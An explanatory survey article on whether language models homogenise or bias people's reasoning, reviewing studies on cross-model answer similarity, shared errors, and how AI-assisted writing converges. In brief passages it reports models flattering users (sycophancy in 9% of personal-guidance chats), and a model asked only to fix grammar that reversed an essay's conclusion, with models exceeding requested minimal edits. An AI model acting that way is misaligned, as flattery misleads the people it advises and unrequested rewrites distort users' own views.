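# Whether language models make people reason alike, and when their influence becomes steering

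## What does it mean for language models to homogenise reasoning or bias users?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on language models. People use them to look things up and draft text, and many also ask them for advice, such as whether to take a job, whether a symptom needs a doctor, or how to answer a difficult message. When many people consult the same few models, their thinking may grow more alike. Researchers call this homogenisation, or convergence, meaning that answers, ideas or decisions vary less from person to person. A model can also bias people, moving their conclusions in one direction, without making them any more alike. People can also come to rely on a model so heavily that they stop judging its advice at all.

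### How developers make a language model

Developers cut a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program checks which token actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. Over a huge number of adjustments, the model picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument, because these help it predict text. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

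A model at this stage continues text well but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Human evaluators then rate its answers, and another round of training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. This last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes models more helpful, but it also means that the tastes of the evaluators, and of the company that instructs them, influence what every user reads.

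### Who uses them, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of the company's September developer conference, reports 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily.

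Most of this use goes to a few companies. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, reports estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that ChatGPT had 55.7% of web traffic to generative AI sites in October 2026, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%, leaving under 9% for all other sites. These estimates exclude phone apps. The market is still changing, as Claude's share was only 2.3% a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts chatbot messages into three kinds by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means wanting a piece of work, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting anything back. In an earlier count, reported in UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), asking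 is still the largest category outside work, while at work people are more than twice as likely as they are elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something.

Many questions people ask chatbots don't concern decisions, but 20% of the adults in the Pew Research Center survey use chatbots for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, looks more closely at personal decisions. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. There were about 38,000 of these, or 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. According to ThePrint's report on the study, 94% of legal questions were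 high-stakes, as were 82% of parenting questions and 81% of health questions.

On services of this size, six per cent is a great many decisions. But Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude's advice changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

### The argument that models make people alike

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that language models threaten the variety in how people write, see the world and reason. They say the training text overrepresents dominant languages and outlooks. Training then favours frequent patterns over rare ones, so a model's answers cluster near the norms of English-speaking, well-off people in rich countries. Users everywhere take their answers from the same few models, often settling for a suggestion that seems good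 enough. Their model-assisted writing then enters public discussion and the training data for later models, which reinforces the narrowing.

People had similar worries about writing, schools and search engines, which also gave many people the same material. Sourati and colleagues reply that people still have to absorb what a book or teacher offers and adapt it to what they already know, and that this work produces variety. A language model can supply the finished reasoning, including the conclusion and wording. Even people who never use one may be affected. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, quotes Sourati on the pressure people feel to speak like everyone around them because it seems "more credible or socially acceptable".

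Next-token prediction does not by itself narrow a model's answers, although an earlier version of *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) blamed it for doing so because it favours likely continuations. Suppose that 70% of the texts on a question give one answer and 30% give another. A model that had learned this perfectly would assign the minority answer a probability of 30%, and a program that drew answers in proportion to the model's probabilities would give it three times in ten. The minority answer disappears only if the program always takes the most likely option, or if something in training has pushed the 70% towards 100%.

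RLHF can do that if evaluators tend to prefer the familiar answer. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes research in which adjusting models to preferences reduced the variety of concepts across simulated populations. Sourati and colleagues also cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, questionnaires on values and morals 1,000 times, at a setting chosen to make its answers as varied as possible. The answers still varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and they resembled the answers of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Picking the most likely token therefore cannot fully explain the lack of variety. However, the model is now old, and the test examined its answers rather than its effect on what users think.

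The paper by Sourati and colleagues is an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Its support is uneven across the three areas it covers. On language, it cites research in which polishing people's texts with a model made it harder to predict an author's age, gender or politics from the writing. On reasoning, much of the evidence is about models alone. In one cited test, instructing GPT-4o to work step by step made it four times slower to learn a classification rule that had exceptions. The paper also cites experiments in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more detailed ideas that were also more similar to one another. Similar ideas are a reason to suspect similar reasoning, but two people can reach the same idea by different routes. Sourati and colleagues note that nobody has yet followed users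 over the long term to see how their reasoning changes.

### Convergence, shift and dependence

The argument combines several effects that can occur separately, as a small example shows. Five people rate a proposal 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, for an average of 5. They then talk to a language model.

Suppose first that each person ends up one point more favourable, at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average has risen to 6, but the five disagree as much as before, so their views have shifted without converging. We would expect this from a slanted model, meaning one that its developer has instructed or trained to favour one side, if it moved everyone equally. A researcher who checked only whether people had become more alike would miss the shift.

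Suppose instead that the conversation halves each person's distance from 5. The views become 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5. They have converged, but their average is still 5, so a researcher who compared only averages would find no change.

Homogenisation and bias can also occur together. Sourati and colleagues argue that people are drawn towards a centre that is not their own, which would produce both. If five people's ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each moves halfway to 8, the ratings become 5, 6, 6.5, 7 and 8, which are closer together and more favourable on average.

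Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because one trusts the source, without having the reasons for it or being able to assess them. People may become dependent in this way without changing their opinions. If the model gives each of the five a confident defence of the view they already had, then after a few months of such conversations each may hold that view because the model's answers supported it, even though they could once have explained it themselves. A survey would still record 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The difference would appear only if someone asked for their reasons, or if the model's answers changed and theirs changed too.

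| What happens to the five | Views afterwards | Average | Standard deviation | Average pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Shift only | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Convergence only | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Shift and convergence | 5, 6, 6.5, 7, 8 | 6.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Dependence only | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 | 2.8 |

Dependence is not a fault in itself, since nearly everyone depends on doctors and atlases in this sense. It also differs from over-reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. A person could depend entirely on a model that happened to be right every time without over-relying on it.

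An adviser can even drive people apart. A sycophantic model tends to flatter users and support what they already lean towards, so it can give different users different answers. If it pushed the person at 2 down to 1 and the person at 8 up to 9, the average would stay at 5 while the spread grew. This could happen in practice, since Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

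### How to measure spread

The last two columns of the table hold the usual measures. To get the standard deviation, one squares each person's distance from the average, averages the squares and takes the square root. The original five people are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points from their average, so the squares add up to 20 and average 4, and the standard deviation is 2. Many studies correct for working from a sample by dividing the sum of squares by one less than the number of people, which here would give a standard deviation of 2.24. Squaring gives extra weight to people far from the average.

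The average pairwise distance is the average of the distances between every possible pair of people, so it doesn't use the middle. Five people form ten pairs, and the distances here add up to 28, so the average is 2.8.

Both measures reduce a group to one number, so they can miss some kinds of convergence. Six people split evenly between 3 and 7 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the same as the original five, although they hold only two views between them. Something similar could happen if two models each drew their users to a different answer. The average pairwise distance differs only modestly, at 2.4.

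Essays, ideas and computer code have no ten-point scale or obvious average, so researchers mostly compare them in pairs and must first decide how to measure the distance between them. The result can depend on that choice. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) measured the similarity of code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, between 2019 and mid-2026. One measure compared short strings of literal text and gave more weight to rare ones. The other used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that pieces of code with a similar purpose lie close together. The submissions had become more alike by the first measure, but Burtch found no evidence of this by the second. He concludes that convergence in language need not mean convergence in ideas, and that existing studies rarely distinguish the two. Poor embeddings could miss a real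 convergence, but the result still means that anyone who infers similar thinking from similar wording needs to justify that inference.

### When a narrower spread is good and when it is bad

Burtch also found contestants converging on 42 as their random seed, the starting value that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42 as a joke from a comic novel, and language models may be reinforcing the habit. Little is lost, since almost any seed would work. Sourati and colleagues grant that some standardisation helps people communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can protect speakers of nonstandard dialects from prejudice. They add that standardisation can erase useful signals, such as changes in a person's writing that may point to early Alzheimer's disease.

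When a question has a right answer, the value of convergence depends on where that answer lies. Suppose the five people whose distances from 5 the model halved were estimating some quantity. The standard deviation of their estimates falls from 2 to 1 whatever the true value is. If the true value is 5, four of the five move closer to it and nobody moves further away. They have learned something, and the variety they lost was only error. If the true value is 8, the group's average error stays at 3 points, but the one person who had been right now says 6.5.

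A group that has converged on the truth may still have lost independent checks on its answer. If five people take the answer from one model instead of each working it out separately, they provide one check rather than five, however firmly they agree, and the group may be worse off the next time that model is wrong. Questions of value may have no true number to compare with, and then the reasons people can give for their views matter more than how far apart those views are.

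## How similar are the answers that different models give?

If competing models gave different answers, people could keep some variety by using different models. To measure how much the answers differ, researchers ask many models the same question many times and compare the results before any user is involved.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as asking for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a setting that allows a lot of randomness.

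The researchers turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compared pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Repeated answers from one model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

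In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted in two dimensions 1,250 answers from 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time. The answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The researchers warn that people who combine several models may get less variety than they expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test in September 2026 with 15 newer models. The two-dimensional plot kept at most 41% of the variation in the answers' embeddings, and three clustering methods that used far more of that variation found at least four groups for every topic. The researchers also had a language model read each answer and note what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and some answers made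 more than one comparison. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the models they had tested, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers were hardly more varied than it implied, since 90% of them used the same image. Time was also a favourable case for finding similarity, because it produced the most similar answers within each model of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

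Their more important objection is to the baseline. Two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they will look more alike than answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers told ideas apart, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

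Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, so models that repeat the image might be reproducing a human habit faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but dropped the ones they found because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures to see what embeddings miss. On each measure, a score of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as answers picked at random. The score was 0.905 for embeddings, 0.805 for a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content, and only 0.341 for a measure of shared wording. The models mostly gave similar content in different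 words, and content is what matters for a question about reasoning. When people rated 90 pairs for similarity of meaning, their ratings tracked the sentence-by-sentence comparison more closely than they tracked the embeddings.

### Are people any more varied?

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing human baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 models that anyone can download 390 prompts in 13 languages. Each prompt also had about three answers from human volunteers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. The gap is modest, and some of it may come from length, since the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. When Davey and colleagues compared the similarity of one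 model's repeated answers with that of people's answers, shortening the answers barely changed the gap, but they do not report that check for answers from different models.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that asked for a single word, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% for tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The one-word limit didn't cause this agreement, because the models also named "oak" first 95% of the time when they could answer at any length.

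Models that avoided the most common answer often gave the same second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were mustard. Asking for something unusual did little to vary the answers. When 44 models were asked for an unusual fruit, they answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. Their strongest rewordings of the prompt cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

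Parikh also scored how conventional each model was. For each answer, he took the share of other models' answers that matched it, adjusted slightly so that it was never zero, and calculated its negative base-2 logarithm. Each extra point means the answer was half as common among other models. Averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model. In 25 models that could answer with or without first reasoning at length, the average was 1.54 with reasoning and 2.10 without, so more reasoning made the choices more conventional.

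Parikh compared the models' answers with published lists of the first example people gave for each category. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. Only 31% of people named "oak" as their first tree. Because each model had answered eight times and each person once, Parikh also counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data. The most common answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's.

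The human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004, who each listed several examples, so the procedures differed. One of the two reversals was for countries, where 66% of the students named their own and the models had none to name. Still, differences in procedure would have to be very large to explain a gap this wide.

It does little harm if chatbots name the same tree. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tests agreement on something closer to judgment, namely which sentences in a text matter. Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work for a company called Glasp, took 120 web pages that people had highlighted for their own purposes and asked 18 models to rank the sentences by importance. On a typical page of 70 sentences, two readers who each marked 14 had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9.

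Some overlap arises because people and models both favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated this overlap and subtracted it. The remaining overlap was 4% of the chosen sentences for two readers, 9.3% for the median pair of models, and 20.3% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Pairs of small models agreed no more than pairs of readers did.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe see it as a strength that nobody told the readers what to look for, because instructions make people more alike. But all the models had the same instruction, which could explain part of the gap. Asking a group of readers to rank the sentences by importance would show how much.

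*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 models and 500 people the same questions about 25 situations where the law relies on what is reasonable. Each question called for a number, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how long a government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the others gave the ideal one. The models' answers mostly stayed within the human range but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

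Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were more favourable to governments and corporations than people's answers were, and tended to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. They call these findings preliminary. If the findings hold up, people who adopted the models' answers could become more alike and also shift in a particular direction.

Whether models are growing more alike depends on the measure. In the highlighting study, agreement beyond chance was 5.6% for two models from 2024 and 17.8% for two from 2026. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while some recent Claude models became less so. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of downloadable models released between 2024 and 2026. Each model's own answers became more repetitive, but differences between models grew on 14 of the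 21 measures where they changed significantly. Many of those measures concern wording and layout, so models could increasingly select the same points and still present them differently.

### Compared with a web search

People use chatbots in place of other sources, so it is also useful to compare chatbots' answers with what people would otherwise have found. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and K-pop, in 200 ways. They used software to split the answers into about 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning.

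Wright and colleagues then measured diversity with a formula that ecologists use for species. The score is e raised to the sum of −p ln p over all groups, where p is the share of claims in each group. A model that spread its claims evenly over 1,000 groups would score 1,000, but it would score much lower if most of its claims fell into a few of those groups.

The top 40 Google results had an average diversity score of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the best model. A University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but 2,621 is 15.7% less than 3,110. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum because the web sample covered less of what was available than the model samples did.

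Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so this comparison covers what many users would find collectively. It also measures each model's range separately, and two models with narrow ranges could still make different claims. Encouragingly, diversity rose over three years in every model family except Qwen. Giving models web pages to draw on increased it further, although larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

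### Why models resemble one another

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. Some also learn from text that other models wrote, and companies use similar methods to turn their models into assistants. Jiang and colleagues suspect that shared data causes the similarity, but they could not check because the companies keep their training details secret. A few developers publish their models at every stage of training, so researchers can see when the similarity appears.

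In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (August 2026), Fortier, Chen and West gave the 100 hivemind requests to successive versions of four such models. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and later training on preferences and checkable tasks made them only slightly more so. RLHF and related methods therefore can't fully explain the similarity, even if they narrow a model's answers further.

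Fortier and colleagues next tested whether the favourite answers came from the fine-tuning examples. They trained a base model, which has learned only to continue text, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. It still settled on a favourite image for four of their five test topics. They then added one example comparing time to a sandwich, but the trained model didn't adopt it, and its most common answer was still a river. In a further test, the model needed five to seven repetitions to adopt an implausible image of time, while a single example strengthened an image it already favoured.

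A suitable prompt could bring out a model's favourite answers even without fine-tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 completed a plain opening to a metaphor about time with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." preceded the same opening, 87% of its completions used a river. Fortier and colleagues conclude that models pick up these preferences in their first round of training and that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens them.

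But the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly chose a thief under the same prompt. Early training may explain why each model produces one metaphor most often, but it doesn't fully explain why finished models from different companies so often produce the same one. Fortier and colleagues tested only small base models on five metaphor topics, and they did not examine the models' training text.

In his broader census, Parikh asked three published model series the 96 one-word questions at each stage and counted how often they gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

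| Series | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning again made the biggest difference, though part of the jump comes from a base model learning to answer questions. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities inside the base models. Among about six leading answers per category, the base models already gave the highest probability to the most common one in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone does not explain the favourites. If models drew their answers according to how common each word is in English, the top answer would make up about 12% of answers on average, rather than the 63% Parikh observed.

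Some shared answers seem to emerge after pretraining. The OLMo 3.1 base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but did so 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Developers can also weaken the effect. Of two DeepSeek models that share a base model, one repeated the same answer all eight times in 35 categories and the other in only 7. Parikh attributes the difference to their later training, most of which affected how widely the second model varied its answers.

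### Do models make the same mistakes?

Similar answers are most dangerous when they are wrong, because consulting a second model then won't reveal the first one's mistake. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability without searching the web or explaining its reasoning. Its error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between the errors of pairs of models was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster.

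The conclusion does not follow, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are not. Suppose half of the events happen, so the outcomes have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.25. Suppose also that two forecasters produce random numbers with a variance of 0.04, unrelated to each other and to the events. Each forecaster's errors then have a variance of 0.04 + 0.25, or 0.29. The errors share only the outcome, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.25. Their correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation for Spiro's models.

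Forecasters with some skill give a similar result. Suppose that two of them average 0.65 for events that happen and 0.35 for those that don't, and that their forecasts vary independently around these averages with a variance of 0.04. Their average errors are −0.35 and +0.35, which adds 0.35², or 0.1225, to both the variance and the covariance. The correlation is 0.1225/0.1625, or 0.75. Their mean squared error would be 0.1625, close to the 0.161 to 0.183 of the real models. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore about what we might see from models this accurate, even if their errors were related only through the outcome itself.

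This does not show that the models are independent. A fairer test would compare them separately on events that happened and events that didn't, because the outcome is the same within each group and subtracting a constant cannot create a correlation. Spiro also contrasts his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but takes these from another study. Correlations between individual Metaculus forecasters might be far higher if he applied his formula to them on the same questions. The models are several generations old, so we can learn little from the result about how accurately current models forecast or how far they share errors.

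Rough numerical estimates provide better evidence of shared mistakes. Even unrelated guesses tend to be too low for huge quantities and too high for tiny ones, which can make their errors correlate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) adjusts for a common trend of this kind and still reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation. With errors this closely related, an average of 30 estimates from different models is equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. These were small models, however, and in the highlighting study small models agreed with one another much less than the leading ones did.

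## Do people's writing and ideas become more alike when they use models?

Similar answers from models make people's work more alike only if people keep those answers. A writer can reject a suggestion, rework it or ask for another. Researchers therefore compare the finished work of people who used a model with that of people who did not.

### Experiments with stories and ideas

In an early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked people to write a short story on a randomly assigned topic and gave some of them access to AI-generated ideas. Tech Brew (2024) reported that the ideas made individual stories more creative but also made the stories more similar to each other. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though widespread use reduced the variety of the stories. Meincke,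 Nave and Terwiesch found a similar loss of variety in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025).

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. Many of the studies measured similarity with embeddings, and others asked experts to rate how much the meanings varied. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work made with AI was more alike, with an average effect of d = 0.334 across the studies' 61 results. Publication bias does not explain the effect.

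The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width with and without AI, a d of 0.334 means that about 63% of the scores without AI fall below the AI group's average, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. With one score picked at random from each group, the AI score would be higher about 59% of the time. This is a small effect that would be hard to notice in a single office or classroom.

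The increase in similarity was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did a very open exercise, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). People may depend more on the model's predictable suggestions when the problem is defined. If so, personal decisions could be more vulnerable than these averages suggest, since deciding whether to take a job is also a defined problem.

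De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect to fixation, which psychologists observed long before chatbots. People who see examples tend to produce ideas close to them, and language models show similar examples to very many people at about the same time. The control groups worked alone, but outside an experiment, someone without a chatbot might search the web or ask a colleague, and those sources can cause fixation too. Comparing chatbot users with people working alone could therefore exaggerate how much similarity the models add.

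If similar suggestions cause the convergence, varied suggestions should reduce it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) supports this with personas, which are characters that a model adopts. However, reducing the loss of variety doesn't show that AI can increase variety. To show that, an experiment would have to find more variety among people who saw AI ideas than among people who worked without them.

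### Does the similarity last?

People might also pick up a model's habits and keep them. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 61 students over a week. Each day the students listed uses for an everyday object and proposed a solution to a product-design problem. Everyone worked unaided on the first and last days. In between, 31 used ChatGPT and 30 continued alone.

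The students with ChatGPT produced more novel and useful ideas while they had it, but lost nearly all of this advantage on the last day. Their ideas still remained more alike than the control group's. On the first day, the average cosine similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the control group. About a month after the experiment, when both groups listed uses for a sponge without help, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the control group.

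If this result is right, the students kept some of the model's narrowness but not its quality. But the groups were small, and each student's ideas appear in many of the pairs being averaged, so a few students with similar habits could produce much of the gap. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence in some of their 19 studies, but call this evidence preliminary.

### Published writing since ChatGPT

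Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for effects outside experiments, where people decide for themselves when to use a model. Their study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, covered over 880,000 texts and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Most of the texts were Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, which the researchers used to follow changes in writing from 2018 onwards.

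The researchers scored each text on five features of what they call writing complexity. Four measure vocabulary, including the share of different words in a text and the number of words that appear only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated how much these features varied from text to text.

The variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the abstracts it was already falling and began to fall faster, while on Reddit it fell gradually. In the news articles it dropped immediately, which is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because few reporters could have adopted it in its first month. Estimated AI use helped predict later changes in variance in the abstracts and on Reddit, but not in the news articles.

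The study's best-known figure, a 21% to 50% cut in variance (an 11% to 29% fall in the standard deviation), comes from a separate test. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with instructions such as rephrasing the text or correcting its grammar. In the main results, variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It rose by 23% in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

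No writer accepted or rejected these changes, so the test measures what a model does to a text when its user keeps everything. The models tested are now several generations old. The rewriting also shifted the texts in a common direction. After a model had rewritten the texts, programs that predict a writer's traits from their prose more often classified the writers as older, male and Democratic.

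Sourati and colleagues expect later models' training data to reinforce the narrowing. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) show mathematically that this need not happen. They assume that each writer settles on a mixture of their own preferred style, r, and the model's style, q. If the model's share is λ, two writers with preferred styles r₁ and r₂ end up at (1 − λ)r₁ + λq and (1 − λ)r₂ + λq.

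Subtracting one writer's style from the other's leaves (1 − λ)(r₁ − r₂). With λ at 0.3, the difference between the writers is 30% smaller than it would be without the model, whatever the model's style is. Retraining the model on their writing changes q, which moves both writers but doesn't bring them closer together. They would move closer only if they gave the model more weight or their own preferences converged. Personalised models can preserve more variety. The theory covers only style, and Thejaswi and colleagues add that some convergence makes writing clearer.

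### Does rewriting leave the meaning alone?

Sourati and colleagues report that the rewritten texts kept their core content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated almost all the pairs very similar. But two texts on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they reach different conclusions, and most stories don't argue for a conclusion that a model could change.

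*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a student essay which said that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that America was perhaps not ready for them. The researchers asked Claude Haiku only to correct the grammar, but it reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the statement that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense.

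The essay was one of 86 that students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to Claude Haiku, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

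Some of that common movement must be a change of style, since the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions and removed personal anecdotes. The researchers illustrate the altered conclusions with examples, from which we can't tell how often such changes happen. The two studies could both be right about the embeddings, because each rewritten text may stay close to its original while all of them move in the same direction.

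Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini and the other 45 no model. Of those with access, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and their essays were about as varied as the control group's. The other 27, who used it heavily, produced essays that clustered tightly. The share of these essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than in the control group. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

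The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write for them, and they would have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. A neutral essay also doesn't prove that its writer became neutral, so experiments with slanted writing assistants have to measure people's opinions separately from their text.

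### Code that looks alike but works differently

Wording and ideas are hard to separate in prose, which is partly why Burtch chose to study code. His Kaggle study covers 61,565 submissions to 285 contests, and he compared submissions only within the same contest, where everyone was working on the same problem.

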